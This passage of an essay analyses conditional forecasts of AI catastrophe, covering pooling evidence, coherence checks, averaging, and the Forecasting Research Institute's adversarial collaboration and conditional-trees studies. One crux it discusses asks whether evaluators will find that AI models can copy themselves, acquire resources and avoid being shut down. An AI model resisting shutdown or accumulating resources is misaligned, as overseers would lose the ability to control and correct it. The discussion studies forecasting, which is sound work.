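The gap is harder to close if both forecasters know the rule and have read the same records of the board's past decisions, because neither has a fact to offer that the other lacks. One concludes that the board errs 5 percent of the time. The other thinks it yields so easily to political pressure that it errs half the time. In this case the probability of doom given no pause equals the board's error rate, so their forecasts are 5 and 50 percent.

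### X, Y and the safety test

In a harder version of the case, each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. X knows the board's rule and its error rate but not the test result. Y has seen the test fail but knows nothing about the board. X's forecast is 0.05 and Y's is 1, and neither has made a mistake. The case resembles Sly Pete, except that here the antecedent might still come true.

If X and Y pool their evidence, the probability of doom given no pause is 1. The failed test shows there is a flaw, so there will be no pause only if the board errs, and doom will then follow. X's knowledge of the board makes "no pause" unlikely, but it no longer affects the probability of doom given no pause.

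If instead the board is infallible and Y may have misread the test, the pooled figure is 0, because the absence of a pause would prove that the test was clean and Y had misread it. If both can err, the pooled figure lies in between. Suppose Y misreads one result in ten, whichever way it comes out. Then if there is no pause, either the board has ignored a real flaw (probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225) or Y has misread a clean test (probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0475). The pooled figure is 0.0225/0.07, or about 0.32.

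| | X's figure | Y's figure | Pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the board can err | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Y can err | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both can err | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

If neither could err, X and Y together could rule out "no pause", and there would be no pooled figure to calculate.

Averaging X's and Y's figures would give roughly one half in every row. To find the right answer, X and Y have to tell each other what their evidence is and how it might be wrong.

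Sometimes one forecaster can infer the other's evidence from the figure alone. If X knows that Y could be certain of doom only after seeing a failed test, she can infer that the test failed when Y says "1". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a general theorem about such exchanges, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved. If rational people start from the same probabilities, and their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.) The same reasoning applies to conditional forecasts if we consider only the worlds without a pause.

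The same work warns that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. But the theorem helps explain why two forecasters might understand each other's figures and still say 50 and 5 percent. They probably started from different probabilities, or at least one doubts the other's judgement.

### What each view counts as disagreement

A causal 50 percent and an evidential 5 percent do not really conflict on any view of "if". The views differ on whether there is a real conflict between X and Y, whose figures are of the same kind but rest on different evidence.

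| View of "if" | What X's 0.05 and Y's 1 measure | Whether X and Y disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It states no proposition (Adams, Edgington) | Confidence in doom, supposing no pause | Yes, in their attitudes, but not about the truth of a conditional |
| Material conditional | How fit the conditional is to assert | Only so far as their credences in "no pause ⊃ doom" differ |
| What it states depends on the evidence | Credences in two different propositions | Not if each proposition depends on its speaker's own evidence |
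| It restricts the probability word | Doom's share of the no-pause cases | Only if "likely" refers to the same body of evidence for both |
| It has three values | The chance that the conditional is true, given that it is true or false | Yes, about a sentence that a pause would make void |

The material conditional view has the oddest result. Suppose the forecaster who says 50 percent thinks there is a 10 percent chance of no pause. Her credence in "no pause ⊃ doom" is then 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. If her colleague who says 5 percent thinks the chance of no pause is about 5.3 percent, his credence is also 0.95. On this view they are equally confident in the conditional, even though her probability of doom given no pause is ten times his.

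Defenders of the view that the proposition depends on each speaker's evidence have to explain why X would reply "no, it's unlikely" to Y. They can say that X and Y should be assessing a proposition that depends on their combined evidence. That fits the example, since both want to know the pooled figure.

We can also test for a practical conflict without settling what "if" means. Y would pay almost $1 for a conditional bet that pays $1 if there is no pause and doom follows. X would sell it for 10 cents. This shows that their conditional probabilities differ, but not that either has reasoned badly.

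### Checking one forecaster's figures

Before comparing two forecasters, it is worth checking that each one's own figures fit together. For any A that the forecaster thinks possible,

P(C|A) + P(not C|A) = 1.

Someone who gives 0.50 to "if there is no pause, there will be doom" must give 0.50 to "if there is no pause, there won't be doom". If her two figures add up to more than 1, she may be estimating the probabilities of material conditionals instead of conditional probabilities.

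Her conditional risks, weighted by the probabilities of their antecedents, must also add up to her overall risk:

P(doom) = P(doom|no pause) × P(no pause) + P(doom|pause) × P(pause).

The overall risk must lie between the two conditional risks. Any three of the four figures (the two conditional risks, the overall risk and the probability of a pause) usually determine the fourth. A forecaster who puts the risk at 50 percent without a pause, 10 percent with one and 42 percent overall is implicitly committed to an 80 percent chance of no pause.

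The equation works for any list of antecedents of which exactly one will be true. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland 2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI for each period in which AGI might arrive.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
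| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

He had put the overall risk at about 50 percent, so his figures pass the check. But someone who gave 50 percent for every period would also pass, as would someone who reversed the trend and adjusted the numbers to fit. The check can detect an inconsistent forecast, but passing it doesn't show that a forecast is good.

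The check also applies only to evidential figures. In the invented case, X's causal figures are 0.50 without a pause and 0 with one. A pause and no pause are equally likely, so the weighted average is 0.25, ten times her overall risk of 0.025. A forecaster who fails the check may therefore be answering the causal question consistently.

### Averaging conditional forecasts

People who collect forecasts often publish an average. Suppose Ann puts the probability of no pause at 0.9 and the probability of doom given no pause at 0.1, while Ben puts them at 0.1 and 0.9. Their conditional risks average 0.5.

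But Ann and Ben both give "no pause and doom" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If we average their whole distributions, that probability stays at 0.09 and the probability of no pause becomes 0.5, so the conditional risk is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. A reader who saw only the two averages, 0.5 for no pause and 0.5 for doom given no pause, would multiply them and get 0.25 for the conjunction, nearly three times the probability both forecasters give it.

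The 0.18 figure gives Ann's conditional risk nine times the weight of Ben's, because she thought "no pause" nine times as likely as he did. That is reasonable if we are unsure which of them has the better overall picture, since the absence of a pause would then be evidence in Ann's favour. It is less reasonable if Ann is an expert on politics and Ben is an expert on AI. We might then want to combine Ann's probability for a pause with Ben's for doom given no pause, and neither average does that.

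### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an "adversarial collaboration" from April and May 2023, in which people with opposed views on AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed so much. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists concerned about the risk.

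The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of AI causing extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

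Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them probably wasn't the main cause of the gap. The groups seem to have judged the same evidence differently. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

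The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Nearly all were due to resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then used the weighted sum above to calculate the risk if the answer was no. Of 647 sets of forecasts, only six were still incoherent after participants had a chance to revise them. The test was lenient because participants never stated the risk if the answer was no, so they could fail only if their other figures implied an impossible value for it.

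One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of forecasters, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
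| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and calculated that the answer should close 5.35 percent of the pair's gap on average, or about 1.2 points. Most of this narrowing would come from Yael worrying less if the answer is no, rather than from Blake worrying more if it is yes.

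The 5 percent figure depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as it is now. This is because coherent forecasters can't expect their own probabilities to move in a particular direction, and Blake's would hardly move whatever the answer. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. So the 5 percent is not the share of the disagreement that the question explains, and we can't add such percentages across questions to find how much all the cruxes explain together.

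One question concerned a pause. It asked whether enforced international agreements would halt research on AI capabilities for at least six months by 2030.

| | Chance of such a pause | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 5% | 9% | 21.75% |
| Median sceptic | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The groups differ by a factor of more than 200 on the risk without a pause. Both thought a pause very unlikely, so their disagreement conditional on no pause is nearly the same as their unconditional disagreement. Combining medians can also mislead. The concerned group's medians, weighted together, imply an overall risk of about 21 percent, but the group's initial median was 25 percent. Each median can come from a different person, so the medians can be inconsistent even if each person's own figures are consistent.

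Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the risk "conditional on" a yes. They acknowledge that this phrase can be read causally or evidentially, and they think most participants gave the evidential figure. The fall from 21.75 to 9 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk.

Stella and Vincent, two members of the concerned group, disagreed sharply about what it would be evidence of if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Vincent put the risk at 60 percent if it did and 13.9 percent if it didn't, because he took such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella put it at 1 percent if it did and 19.8 percent if it didn't. She pointed out that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that counted would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Their disagreement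 may come partly from how closely each read the definition. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

Other answers suggest why comparing figures didn't bring the groups together. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their estimates at all. Aumann's theorem gives people no reason to converge unless they regard each other's opinions as rational responses to evidence.

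The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median concerned participant gave these a 40 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave them 30 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon things would go wrong, and how badly.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

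### Conditional trees and later results

In *Conditional Trees*, the Institute's other study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better conditional questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. These events formed a "tree", with each branch showing how much an event would raise or lower the probability of what came after it, whether or not the link was causal.

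The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. Its answer was worth, on average, 6.34 percent as much as learning for certain whether extinction would happen. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting sites.

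These percentages measure how much one person expects to learn, not how much of the gap between two people's forecasts would close. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the sample was small and that participants made some forecasts very quickly. The study supports interviewing experts to find useful questions, but gives little reason to expect that answering those questions would settle the dispute.

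Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a 2025 article on the collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The sceptics came from a tournament that the Institute ran in 2022. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a weak source because it is a page on a book's website, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

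If that is right, it counts against the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. It is less relevant to their conditional judgements, because the median sceptic in the collaboration already thought catastrophe very unlikely despite giving a 90 percent probability to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group's figure was slightly lower, at 88 percent.
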